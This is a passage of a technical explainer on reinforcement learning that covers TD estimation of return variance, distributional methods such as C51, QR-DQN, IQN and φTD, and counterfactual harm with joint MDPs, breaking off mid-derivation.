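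From s0, the TD error is 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 if the next state is s1 and 0.5 × 2 − 3 = −2 if it is s2. Its square is 4 either way. The variance at s1 is zero and the variance at s2 is 4, so later steps add 0.25 × (0 + 4)/2 = 0.5. The total is 4.5, as before. The direct recursion also shows that 4 of the 4.5 comes from which state follows s0, and only 0.5 from the reward from s2.

Cubing the deviation instead of squaring it gives the third central moment, E[δ³ + 3γ²δσ²(S′) + γ³C₃(S′)], where C₃(S′) is the third central moment at the next state. In the example, the first and last terms average to zero. The middle term averages 3 × 0.25 × (2 × 0 − 2 × 4)/2 = −3, so the returns from s0 are skewed to the left. The skew arises because the worse of the two next states also has the more variable return.

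Tamar and colleagues preferred the second moment because the equation for the variance "is not linear". The equation is non-linear only in the mean, which enters through δ². Once the agent knows the mean, the equation is linear in the variance, and ordinary methods for computing values can solve it.

### Learning the moments from experience

An agent that doesn't know the environment's probabilities can estimate the moments by TD learning. After each step, it combines the reward it received with its estimate for the state it reached to get a target. It then moves its estimate for the state it left a small fraction α of the way towards the target. When all the current estimates are correct, the targets for s0 are as follows.

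| Next state | Target for the mean | Target for the second moment | Target for the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| s2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

An agent can estimate the variance indirectly by learning the mean and second moment of the return, then subtracting the squared mean from the second moment. It can also estimate the variance directly by using the targets in the last column.

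Both methods need an estimate for every state, which is impractical when there are too many states to list. In *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor approximated the mean and second moment by weighted sums of features, such as which square of a grid the agent is in. The weights can be learned with TD(0), which adjusts them gradually, or with least-squares TD (LSTD), which solves for them at once from a batch of data. They proved that both algorithms converge to the same approximation, whose error is at most a constant multiple of the smallest error possible with those features.

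They tested LSTD on a simulated pinball maze, where a ball must get past obstacles to a target and its speed varies at random. Each step gives a reward of -1, so the return is minus the number of steps taken. They estimated the standard deviation of the return across the whole maze from 3,000 runs, then again by brute force, with 500 runs from each of 2,500 starting points, or 1.25 million in total. The mean return fell roughly in line with distance from the target, but the standard deviation was higher in an area near the top of the maze, just before the first turn, than at the point farthest from the target. They compared the two estimates only by eye, so the accuracy of the 3,000-run estimate isn't known precisely.

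In their 2016 paper, Tamar and colleagues measured the error for a policy on an American put option, a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price at any time before a deadline. They used 10,000 simulated runs from each of 323 combinations of price and time as the ground truth. With only 2,000 runs in total, LSTD reproduced the main pattern, including ridges that separate states with almost the same mean return but very different variances. A Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the runs from each point separately, would have only about six runs per point from the same total. LSTD was clearly more accurate when there were few runs. Its advantage shrinks with more data because the features limit how closely it can fit the truth, while Monte Carlo estimates keep improving.

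*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) offers an explanation for this efficiency. TD learning in effect averages over more independent runs than Monte Carlo does, because it pools what follows a state across all the runs that reach it, whatever their route. The paper shows that, with enough data, a TD estimate is no noisier than a Monte Carlo one. This result is about noise in the estimated mean, which more data reduces, not the variance of the return itself. The second moment obeys the same kind of recursion as the mean, so its estimate probably benefits in the same way.

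For an agent that learns from one continuous stream of steps, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) derives a number of steps sufficient to bring the errors in both the mean and the variance below a chosen level in every state. The analysis is difficult because the target for the second moment contains the estimated mean, which is still changing. The proof compares the agent with an ideal one that knows the true mean, and bounds the difference between them by the largest error in the mean during the second half of the stream. The method also uses the fact that a return between 0 and H has a variance of at most H²/4.

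Kaya and colleagues extended moment learning to neural networks and trained them on four Atari games. The TD errors fell by several orders of magnitude, so the estimates became more consistent with one another, but they may still be far from the true moments.

### Direct and indirect estimates of the variance

The indirect method can be less noisy than its targets suggest, because it subtracts the square of the mean from the second moment, and the errors in the two can cancel. For s0, the targets for the second moment are 25 and 2, while the direct method's targets are 4 and 5. Suppose all estimates are correct, α is 0.1 and the next state is s1. The second moment rises from 13.5 to 14.65 and the mean from 3 to 3.2, so the indirect estimate of the variance becomes 14.65 − 10.24 = 4.41. The direct estimate becomes 4.45. The errors cancel only if the estimates of the mean and the second moment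 move together. If the mean had stayed at 3, the indirect estimate would have jumped to 5.65.

In *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods*, Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues (2018) ran the direct and indirect methods 30 times each on a four-state chain whose rewards had a mean and variance of 1. The two methods performed similarly when the mean and the second moment used the same step size α. When the mean learned ten times as fast, the indirect estimate of the variance first fell well below zero, because the squared mean grew faster than the second moment, while the direct estimate rose smoothly to the right value. When the mean learned ten times as slowly, both methods overshot, the indirect one by more. The indirect method was also noisier than the direct one when the researchers fixed the means at their true values.

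These experiments measured the variance of the λ-return, a mixture of the actual return and the agent's own value estimates. This variance is smaller than that of the full return because the recursion multiplies γ² by λ², which was 0.81 on the chain. The comparison between the methods is still informative.

Errors in the mean affect the two methods differently. Suppose the estimate of V(s0) is stuck at 3.5 instead of 3 and everything else is correct. The indirect estimate of the variance is then 13.5 − 12.25 = 1.25. If the mean is stuck at 2.5, the indirect estimate is 13.5 − 6.25 = 7.25. The direct estimate is 4.75 in both cases, because an error of e in the mean at s0 adds e² to the average squared TD error.

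Sherstan and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated five-state MDP by adding fixed random errors to the means. The direct estimates tended to be too high, while the indirect estimates were closer to the true value on average but far more scattered. The direct method had the lower total squared error. For an agent that has to act on one estimate, the scatter matters more than the average over many runs.

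They also proved a bound on the direct method's error. If the squared error in the mean and a discounted sum of later interactions between TD errors and errors in the mean are both at most ε, then the variance estimate is off by at most 3ε. The second condition is hard to check in practice, and they say the effect of these accumulated errors needs more study.

Sato, Kimura and Kobayashi used the simplest form of the direct method in 2001. Sherstan and colleagues later extended it to λ-returns, state-dependent discounts and learning about one policy from data collected by another. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) then used a direct estimate to train policies that trade off mean return against variance. This is harder than estimating the variance of a fixed policy. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) cite Sobel's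 finding that variance lacks the monotonicity that standard policy-improvement methods need.

### Negative variances, large returns and rare events

Approximation with features can make an estimated variance negative even after learning has finished. Tamar and colleagues show this with a chain of 30 states, where each step costs 1 and the agent moves towards the exit with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3. They fitted a straight line to the mean and a quadratic curve to the second moment, and the resulting variance was negative in the two states nearest the exit. Using such a variance in Cantelli's inequality would give a negative bound on a probability.

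The simplest remedy is to replace negative variances with zero, but this makes the return in those states look certain. Tamar and colleagues suggest two others. The first, for an agent that fits the mean and second moment directly to observed returns and their squares, is to use the same features for both. If those features can represent a constant, the variance can't be negative once there is enough data. The second is to add the constraint that the variance is non-negative to the LSTD equations. This worked on the chain, but they note that it can increase the error in other cases.

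Sherstan and colleagues compared the two TD methods on a similar 30-state chain, and the direct method was far more accurate over 100 runs. They ran both methods with the step size that worked best for the indirect method, so the tuning did not favour the direct method. The direct method's target is a sum of two non-negative numbers, so its estimate can never become negative if each state has a separate estimate, the starting values are non-negative and the step size is at most 1.

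Large returns make the indirect method sensitive to small errors in the mean. If the reward at s0 were 1,000 instead of 0, the variance would still be 4.5, but the second moment would be about 1,006,014. Overestimating the mean at s0 by 1, or 0.1%, would then give a variance of about −2,000 with the indirect method and 5.5 with the direct method.

Sherstan and colleagues expect the direct method to have the greatest advantage in problems like a helicopter task where the penalty for a crash is a million points. They suggest that estimating the second moment may not be feasible there. The direct method avoids subtracting two huge numbers, but it still has to learn about crashes from data. Suppose one flight in 10,000 crashes and all other returns are close to zero. The variance is about 100 million, but an agent has a 90% chance of making 1,000 flights without a crash, in which case it would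 estimate the variance as almost zero. Estimating the variance with a standard error of 10% would take about a million independent flights.

Higher moments take more data to estimate, even without rare disasters. For normally distributed returns with a known mean, a standard error of 10% requires 200 independent returns for the second central moment, about 1,070 for the fourth, 4,500 for the sixth and 18,000 for the eighth. When the moments are computed recursively, errors in the lower moments add to the sampling error, because each moment's targets include the estimates of all lower moments.

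An agent can also learn the return distribution itself and compute its moments. *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) develops statistical inference for this approach, including for features of the distribution beyond the mean.

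## How can an agent learn the whole return distribution?

The moment recursions came from averaging powers of R + γG′. An agent that wants the full return distribution can skip the averaging and use the equation as it stands:

$$G(s) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma\, G(S').$$

The D means that the two sides have the same distribution, though they may differ on any particular run. The equation is called the distributional Bellman equation. Research on return distributions dates back to the 1970s, but reinforcement learning long used them only for special purposes, such as risk-sensitive algorithms. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) built a general learning method on the equation.

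### One backup

A backup computes the return distribution at a state from the distributions at its possible next states. In the earlier example, s0 leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. The return from s1 is 10, and the return from s2 is 0 or 4 with equal probability.

| Step | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Mix the distributions at s1 and s2 | 10 (50%), 4 (25%), 0 (25%) |
| Multiply each return by γ = 0.5 | 5 (50%), 2 (25%), 0 (25%) |
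| Add the reward at s0, which is 0 | 5 (50%), 2 (25%), 0 (25%) |

The last row gives the shortfall probability for any fixed baseline. For example, it is 25% for a baseline of 1 and 50% for a baseline of 2.4.

For a single baseline b, the recursion is

$$P(G(s) < b) = E\big[F_{S'}\big((b-R)/\gamma\big)\big],$$

where F with subscript S′ is the chance of a return below the given level from the next state. The chance of less than 2.4 from s0 is therefore the average of the chances of less than 4.8 from s1 (0%) and s2 (100%). The baseline changes at every step, so an agent that stores the shortfall probability for only one baseline can't update it.

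### Why repeated backups converge

Showing that repeated backups improve an agent's initial guess requires a measure of distance between distributions. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability p over a distance d takes p × d units of work. It equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, the curves that show the probability of a return at or below each level. The Cramér distance squares the gap between these curves before adding it up, then takes the square root.

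Suppose the next state's return is certain to be 11, but the agent estimates it as 10. The Wasserstein distance between the true and estimated distributions is 1. A backup with γ = 0.5 turns these returns into 5.5 and 5, which reduces the distance to 0.5. Adding the same reward to both doesn't change the distance, and mixing several next states can't produce an error larger than the largest error among them. Each backup therefore multiplies the largest Wasserstein error over all states by at most γ. This makes the backup a contraction, which Bellemare and colleagues used to prove that repeated backups for a fixed policy converge to the true return distributions. Each backup also multiplies the largest Cramér distance over all states by at most √γ.

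Neither distance measures the error in a shortfall probability. The largest such error over all baselines is essentially the Kolmogorov distance, the greatest vertical gap between the two curves. In the example, this distance is 100% before the backup (at a baseline of 10.5) and still 100% afterwards (at 5.25). Bellemare and colleagues point out that the backup is not a contraction in this distance. The shortfall probability for a given baseline still converges, unless the return has a positive probability of equalling that baseline, but the contraction result doesn't bound the error after a finite number of backups.

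### When the agent also chooses its actions

The guarantee applies to a fixed policy. An agent looking for the best policy usually backs up the distribution of the next action with the highest estimated mean, and a tiny error can change which action that is.

Bellemare and colleagues give an example without discounting. State x1 always leads to x2 with no reward. At x2, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.01. Suppose the agent estimates the risky action's rewards as 0.99 or −1.01, a Wasserstein error of 0.02. It then chooses the safe action, and the backup assigns x1 a guaranteed return of 0. The Wasserstein error at x1 is 1, although the mean is wrong by only 0.01.

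The estimated means still converge, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The distributions eventually converge too if only one policy is optimal, but they may not if several are tied. Actions A and B from the first section both have a mean of 11, so an agent that maximises the mean may take either. In a state that leads to this choice, the agent's estimated chance of getting less than 10.5 could keep switching between 10% and 90%, depending on how it breaks the tie.

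### Fixed returns, learned probabilities: C51

Exact backups soon become impractical, so agents store an approximation of the return distribution. If each reward has two possible values, 20 steps can produce more than a million different returns.

C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, uses a fixed grid of 51 evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10. A neural network outputs a probability for each of them. After a step from state s with action a, reward r and next state s′, the algorithm does the following:

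1. It finds the action a* with the highest estimated mean at s′.
2. It replaces each grid return z with r + γz, cutting off anything beyond the ends of the grid.
3. It splits the probability of each moved return between the two nearest grid returns, giving more to the closer one. This step is the projection.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ(s, a), where mᵢ is the target probability of grid return i and pᵢ is the predicted one.

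The projection can change the shortfall probability a lot. Suppose the grid has only the returns 0, 2.5 and 5. In the distribution for s0, the returns 0 and 5 are already on the grid. The return of 2 is four-fifths of the way from 0 to 2.5, so 80% of its probability goes to 2.5 and 20% to 0.

| | True distribution | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 0 (25%), 2 (25%), 5 (50%) | 0 (30%), 2.5 (20%), 5 (50%) |
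| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| Chance of less than 1 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of less than 2.4 | 50% | 30% |

The mean stays at 3. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) prove in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the mean never changes if the returns lie within the grid's range. The variance rises, as Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) also observed in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* when they ran categorical learning on a chain of states. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is only 0.2, yet the chance of a return below 2.4 is wrong by 20 percentage points.

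A finer grid reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. C51's own grid has a spacing of 0.4 and includes both 0 and 2, so it would give the correct 50% for a baseline of 2.4. But the grid doesn't include 5, so C51 would move half of that return's probability to 4.8 and estimate the chance of a return below 5 as 75% instead of 50%. The estimate is least reliable when the baseline is close to a likely return.

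*An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the update is no longer a contraction in Wasserstein distance once it includes the projection. But the projection picks the grid distribution closest to the target in Cramér distance, and the update is still a contraction in that distance. This result doesn't fully cover C51, which minimises cross-entropy rather than Cramér distance.

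### Fixed probabilities, learned returns: QR-DQN

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which instead learns N returns θ₁, …, θ_N and fixes the probability of each at 1/N. Each θᵢ estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N), the value that the return stays below with probability τᵢ. With N = 4, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. For s0, the quantiles at these levels are 0, 2, 5 and 5, which reproduce the distribution exactly.

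The agent learns each quantile by minimising the average of the quantile loss

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big),$$

where u is the sampled target minus the estimate, and the indicator is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.1, an estimate that is too low costs 0.1 per unit of error and one that is too high costs 0.9. With step size α, the update for a single sampled target is

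$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\big(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}\{r+\gamma z' < \theta_i\}\big),$$

where z′ is a return drawn from the estimated distribution at the next state. At τ = 0.1 the estimate drops by 0.9α when the target is below it and rises by 0.1α otherwise. These movements balance when 10% of the targets are below the estimate. The neural network version compares every θᵢ with every target r + γθⱼ(s′, a*) and averages over j.

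Minimising the Wasserstein distance to the sampled outcomes gives the wrong distribution. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time and the agent predicts it with probability μ. The distance to a single outcome is 1 − μ if the event happens and μ if it doesn't, so the average is 0.6 − 0.2μ. This is smallest at μ = 1, so the agent would conclude that the event is certain. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that quantile regression avoids this bias and has the same minimiser as the true Wasserstein distance. Dabney and colleagues also prove that the backup and quantile projection together are a contraction in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest difference between matching quantiles.

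Quantile learning needs no preset range of returns, but it can miss rare disasters. Action A pays 2 one time in ten and 12 otherwise. If the agent learns four quantiles, they all equal 12, so it would estimate A's mean as 12 and its chance of falling below 10.5 as zero. QR-DQN uses 200 quantiles, the lowest at the 0.25% level, so a disaster rarer than that would not show up even if the quantiles were learned perfectly.

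QR-DQN also smooths the loss near zero with a Huber loss, applying a squared loss to errors smaller than 1 while keeping the asymmetric weights. This helps training, but the learned returns are no longer exact quantiles.

### Quantiles at any level: IQN

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the network takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile Z_τ(s, a). For each transition the algorithm, IQN, draws random levels τᵢ for the prediction and τ′ⱼ for the target, and computes the errors

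$$\delta_{ij} = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(s', a^*) - Z_{\tau_i}(s,a).$$

It then minimises the Huber quantile loss of δᵢⱼ at level τᵢ, averaged over j and summed over i. To estimate a shortfall probability, one can draw many levels and take the fraction whose quantiles are below the baseline.

IQN can output a quantile at the 0.1% level, which QR-DQN can't, but it rarely trains on levels that low. If the algorithm draws 32 levels per transition, it draws one below 0.1% about once in 31 transitions. The disaster must also appear in the data.

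### Which summaries can be updated exactly?

All these approximations lose information at each backup. Rowland and colleagues asked which summaries of the return distribution avoid this. They call a set of summaries Bellman closed if its values at a state can be computed from only the rewards, γ and the same summaries at the next states, using one formula for every MDP. The mean alone is Bellman closed. The variance alone is not, but the mean and variance together are, as are the first K moments for any K.

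The median is not Bellman closed, because the medians of the next states are not always enough to compute the median at the current state. Suppose a state gives no reward, there is no discounting, and the next state is X with probability 40% and Y with probability 60%. X always returns 4, and Y has a median of 10. If Y always returns 10, the median at the first state is 10. If Y returns 10 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, its median is still 10, but the median at the first state is 4.

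Rowland and colleagues prove that if a finite set of summaries is Bellman closed and each summary is the average of some function of the return, the set must be equivalent to the moments up to some order. A shortfall probability is the average of a function that equals 1 below the baseline and 0 elsewhere, so no finite set of shortfall probabilities is Bellman closed. They also show that the quantiles in QR-DQN and the probabilities in C51 are not Bellman closed. An agent can therefore either compute moments exactly and get only a bound on the shortfall probability, or approximate the distribution and get a direct estimate that may be too high or too low.

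C51 in effect learns softened shortfall probabilities. A return at or below one grid point counts fully, a return at or above the next doesn't count, and a return in between counts in part. On the grid of 0, 2.5 and 5, a return of 2 counts as 0.2, which explains the 30% in the table. If the grid has K points and covers all possible returns, the average error in these softened probabilities is at most γ/(2(1 − γ)(K − 1)). With 51 points, this bound is 9 percentage points at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, where it is too loose to be useful. Rowland and colleagues note that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice.

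With summaries that aren't Bellman closed, the agent has to find a distribution that fits the stored summaries, back it up, and calculate new summaries from the result. Rowland and colleagues showed that skipping the first step can ruin the estimate. They used expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. For a return of 0 or 10 with equal chance, the expectiles at levels 25% and 75% are 2.5 and 7.5. If the agent treats these two numbers as the possible returns, the variance falls from 25 to 6.25 in one backup, even without discounting, and it keeps falling with each further backup. In their experiment, the estimated distribution soon collapsed to a single point. When they included the first step, the estimate stayed accurate.

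IQN has the same limitation as other quantile methods, according to *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper describes several ways around it, including learning expectiles and quantiles together and learning a set of representative returns directly.

### Learning with characteristic functions

C51 fixes the returns and QR-DQN fixes the probabilities because the projection is then easy to compute. Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues (2026), in *φTD*, avoid computing a projection at all by using the characteristic function,

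$$\varphi_s(\omega) = E\big[e^{i\omega G(s)}\big].$$

It contains the same information as the distribution, expressed as a function of the frequency ω. For s0 it is 0.25 + 0.25e^(2iω) + 0.5e^(5iω). The distributional Bellman equation becomes

$$\varphi_s(\omega) = E\big[e^{i\omega R}\,\varphi_{S'}(\gamma\omega)\big].$$

The φTD algorithm draws random frequencies ω and reduces the squared difference between the two sides, weighted by 1/ω². Integrated over all frequencies, this weighted squared difference is proportional to the squared Cramér distance. The method works for any family of distributions whose characteristic function has a known formula, including mixtures of normal distributions and sets of returns whose positions and probabilities can both change. On a fixed grid, it can converge only to the same solution as categorical learning with the Cramér distance. With equal fixed probabilities,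 its average updates differ from those of quantile learning only in step size.

Mousseau and colleagues tested the methods on a one-step problem with four kinds of random reward, using 51 returns per distribution. The table gives the average Wasserstein error over five training runs.

| Method | Normal | Cauchy mixture | Normal mixture | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | 0.283 | 0.407 | 0.350 | 0.314 |
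| Quantile | 0.200 | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.247 |
| φTD, fixed probabilities | 0.144 | 0.383 | 0.189 | 0.167 |
| φTD, both adjustable | 0.132 | 0.432 | 0.230 | 0.155 |

Extra flexibility helped in two cases and hurt in the other two, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of fitting more parameters to limited data. The older methods may have been at a disadvantage. The categorical grid ran from −25 to 25 in steps of 1, as large as the standard deviation of the normally distributed rewards. The quantile method used a Huber loss that was quadratic for errors up to 1, which could also distort its quantiles. Because the problem had only one step, it didn't test how errors build up over repeated backups.

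The choice of frequencies matters in longer tasks. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, φTD with fixed probabilities scored 22.0 when the frequencies followed the weighting in the theory and 0.0 when they were drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) extends return distributions to agents that receive several kinds of reward at once, so that the agent learns a joint distribution of the returns.

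### Is a distribution harder to learn than a mean?

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning the full return distribution takes hardly any more data than learning its mean in one standard setting, where the agent can draw as many sample transitions as it likes from every state. The number of samples per state needed to bring the Wasserstein error below ε in all states with high probability grows in proportion to 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³), apart from logarithmic factors. The same rate applies to learning the means. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by about 1,000 in both cases.

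Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the samples, then solves one set of linear equations for the cumulative probabilities at every state and grid return. The grid needs at least 4/((1 − γ)²ε²) + 1 points, but a finer grid doesn't require more samples. The guarantee bounds the Wasserstein error, so it doesn't directly limit the error in a shortfall probability. In the three-point grid example, the Wasserstein error was 0.2 and the shortfall probability was off by 20 percentage points.

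The paper also compares grids with quantiles in small simulated environments. Quantiles were generally more accurate with few points and a low γ, because they can move to where the returns are. Grids were generally faster and more accurate with many points or a high γ. Quantiles did particularly well in environments with little randomness.

### Why do agents that act on the mean benefit?

The original Atari results drew attention to distributional learning because the agents didn't use the distributions to avoid risk. Apart from occasional random moves, C51 and QR-DQN chose the action with the highest estimated mean, as did DQN, an earlier agent that learns only means. The table shows their scores on 57 games as percentages of a human baseline.

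| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 24 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 40 |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% | 41 |

A few games dominate the mean scores. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51, because some runs of Atlantis had exceeded the usual 30-minute limit. Correcting that game's score reduced the mean to 701% and left the median unchanged. The scores also come from each agent's best evaluation during training, which inflates the results of all three. The scores don't measure whether the learned shortfall probabilities were right.

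Bellemare and colleagues suggested several reasons for the improvement. The network might learn more about the game by predicting many probabilities than by predicting one average. The distribution might also be a steadier learning target, and cross-entropy is relatively easy to minimise. In Space Invaders, C51 assigned a substantial probability to a return of zero for actions that would soon lose the game, whereas a mean would have combined losing and surviving into one number.

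Lyle and colleagues compared two agents given exactly the same experience, one that learned means and one that learned distributions. If the means of the learned distributions always match the learned means, the agents choose the same actions, and learning distributions can't improve the score. They proved that the means match in many simple cases, including agents that store a separate distribution for each state and action on a wide enough grid, and some agents that compute cumulative probabilities as weighted sums of features. The match can fail when the agent adjusts individual probabilities instead of cumulative ones, or when it uses a non-linear function such as a neural network.

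Their experiments support this. On a 12 × 12 grid, the agent that adjusted cumulative probabilities performed identically to ordinary Q-learning given the same random seed. On two control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a double pendulum, the linear version of DQN learned faster than the linear distributional agents. With a two-layer neural network, C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same score on the pole task. A distributional agent without C51's softmax layer, which turns the network's outputs into valid probabilities, did much worse on the pendulum. The benefit therefore seems to come from how neural networks learn, including the features in their earlier layers and the softmax. Two small tasks can't establish how much each contributes in Atari games.

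Accurate means may matter too. Quantile learning doesn't preserve the mean, as the example of action A showed, but expectile learning does if it includes the 50% expectile, which is the mean. Rowland and colleagues found in 2019 that an agent with 11 expectiles had a substantially higher mean score on the 57 Atari games than QR-DQN with 200 quantiles. They suggested that the agent's exact treatment of the mean was partly responsible, but didn't test this separately.

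Newer results suggest that the advantage of learning the whole distribution depends on which mean-learning agent it is compared with. Mousseau and colleagues compared φTD with PQN, a recent agent that learns only means, on four simplified Atari games and on Craftax, an open-ended survival game. Several versions of φTD performed about as well as PQN, and some scored higher in some environments. The gap was much smaller than the one between C51 and DQN in 2017.

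## What does "worse than the baseline" mean when the baseline is also uncertain?

If the baseline is a fixed number such as 10.5, an action does worse than the baseline when its return is below that number. If the baseline is a default action or an existing policy, the baseline's return is random too, and "worse than the baseline" can mean three different things.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes an investor, Alice, whose return is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation both equal to 100 dollars. Her AI assistant finds a trade that adds 10 dollars to whatever she would have earned. The chance that the trade leaves her worse off depends on what her return is compared with.

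| Alice's return with the trade is lower than... | Chance |
|---|---|
| the average return without the trade | 46% |
| the return on a separate, independent investment like hers, without the trade | 47% |
| what she would have earned in the same market without the trade | 0% |

Let X be the action's return and Y the baseline's. The chance of doing worse than the baseline can be defined in three ways. The first, P(X < E[Y]), treats the baseline as a fixed number, its mean. This makes sense if the alternative is a budget based on long-run averages. The second compares X with an independent run of the baseline, as when a company tries a new policy in one city and keeps the old one in another. The third compares X with what the baseline would have yielded under the same chance events. Only this third comparison shows whether the choice itself made things worse.

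### Why separate distributions are not enough

The separate distributions of X and Y determine the first two chances but not the third, which also depends on how the two returns vary together. A coupling is a joint distribution that keeps both separate distributions unchanged, and independence is one of many couplings.

Suppose B is the baseline for action A. As before, A's payoff is 12 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise, and B's payoff is 10 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise. The gap is A's payoff minus B's.

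| Coupling | Chance that A pays less than B | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| B pays 20 exactly when A pays 2 | 10% | 36 |
| Independent | 19% | 18 |
| B pays 20 only when A pays 12 | 20% | 16 |

A does worse than B whenever A pays 2, so the chance of A doing worse is at least 10%. The chance is higher if B pays 20 when A would otherwise have done better. The coupling that minimizes the variance of the gap between A and B also has the highest chance of A doing worse, because it replaces one shortfall of 18 with two shortfalls of 8.

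### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show why the coupling can matter. Half of all patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without treatment. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but treatment 2 kills patients who would otherwise have recovered, and these make up 10% of everyone treated.

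The last column of the table covers every treatment with this recovery rate. Here, h is the fraction of patients who recover only if left untreated.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Any treatment with 80% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 40% | 50% − h |
| Recovers only with treatment | 30% | 40% | 30% + h |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 10% | h |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% | 20% − h |

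None of these fractions can be negative, so h is between 0 and 20%. Every value in that range fits the recovery rates. If h is 20%, everyone who dies after treatment would have lived without it. A larger trial would measure the rates of 50% and 80% more precisely but could not narrow the range, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

### Bounds on the fraction harmed

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows how information about individuals can help. Let C be a patient's known characteristics, such as age and test results, and let p₀(C) and p₁(C) be the recovery rates of such patients without and with treatment. The fraction harmed satisfies

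$$E\big[\max\{p_0(C)-p_1(C),\,0\}\big] \;\le\; h \;\le\; E\big[\min\{p_0(C),\,1-p_1(C)\}\big].$$

The lower bound counts the net loss in groups where treatment reduces the recovery rate. The upper bound holds because the people harmed must be among those who would recover untreated and also among those who would die if treated. Kallus proves that no tighter bounds are possible from the same data.

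Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. Treatment lowers the recovery rate from 90% to 70% in the first group and raises it from 10% to 90% in the second. The overall rates are still 50% without treatment and 80% with it, but the range for h is now 10% to 20%. So the treatment harms at least a tenth of patients, and doctors could avoid much of this harm by treating only the second group. The data determine h exactly only if, in almost every group, the outcome of one of the two options is certain.

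Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Switching everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who find work within six months. The lower bound on the fraction harmed by the switch was zero when calculated without personal characteristics, but rose above zero when they were included, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people would therefore find work within six months under private counselling but not under public counselling, although the method cannot identify them.

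There is a similar result for returns with more than two possible values:

$$\sup_z\{P(X<z)-P(Y\le z)\} \;\le\; P(X<Y) \;\le\; 1+\inf_z\{P(X<z)-P(Y\le z)\}.$$

For A and B, it gives 10% and 20%, the lowest and highest figures in the table of couplings. An agent that has learned the two return distributions can calculate this range without more data.

### Joint Markov decision processes

A simulator can save the current state, try each action under the same random events and compare the results, which is impossible with patients. Simulators of deliveries, stock levels and power grids often work this way. An ordinary MDP can't represent this comparison because it gives only the separate probabilities for each action. Kaya and colleagues propose the joint Markov decision process (JMDP), which adds the coupling between the outcomes of different actions to the model.

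At each state, a JMDP draws an outcome table that lists the reward and next state for every action. One random input U, such as the day's traffic, determines the whole table. The agent receives the outcome in the row for the action it takes, and the other rows show what would have happened under the other actions. Suppose a fair coin decides the rewards, and action 1 gives a reward of 1 on heads while action 2 gives 1 on tails. Action 1 then does worse than action 2 half the time. If both actions give 1 on heads, action 1 never does worse, even though the two environments are identical as ordinary MDPs.

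The table couples the actions for only one step. After that, the two imagined futures share a new table if they have reached the same state and use independent tables otherwise. This avoids tracking a growing tree of linked futures, but it also limits what "the same chance events" means. If a storm would delay a delivery van on either of two roads tomorrow, the model treats the two delays as independent unless the state includes the weather forecast or both roads lead to the same place. The gap between two actions in a JMDP is therefore a mixture of the second and third comparisons.

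### Computing the variance of the gap

The variance of the gap depends on the average product of the two returns. Let i and j each stand for a state and an action, and let i′ and j′ be the states and actions that follow. Multiplying the two returns, each of which is a reward plus γ times a later return, gives the second-order joint Bellman equation,

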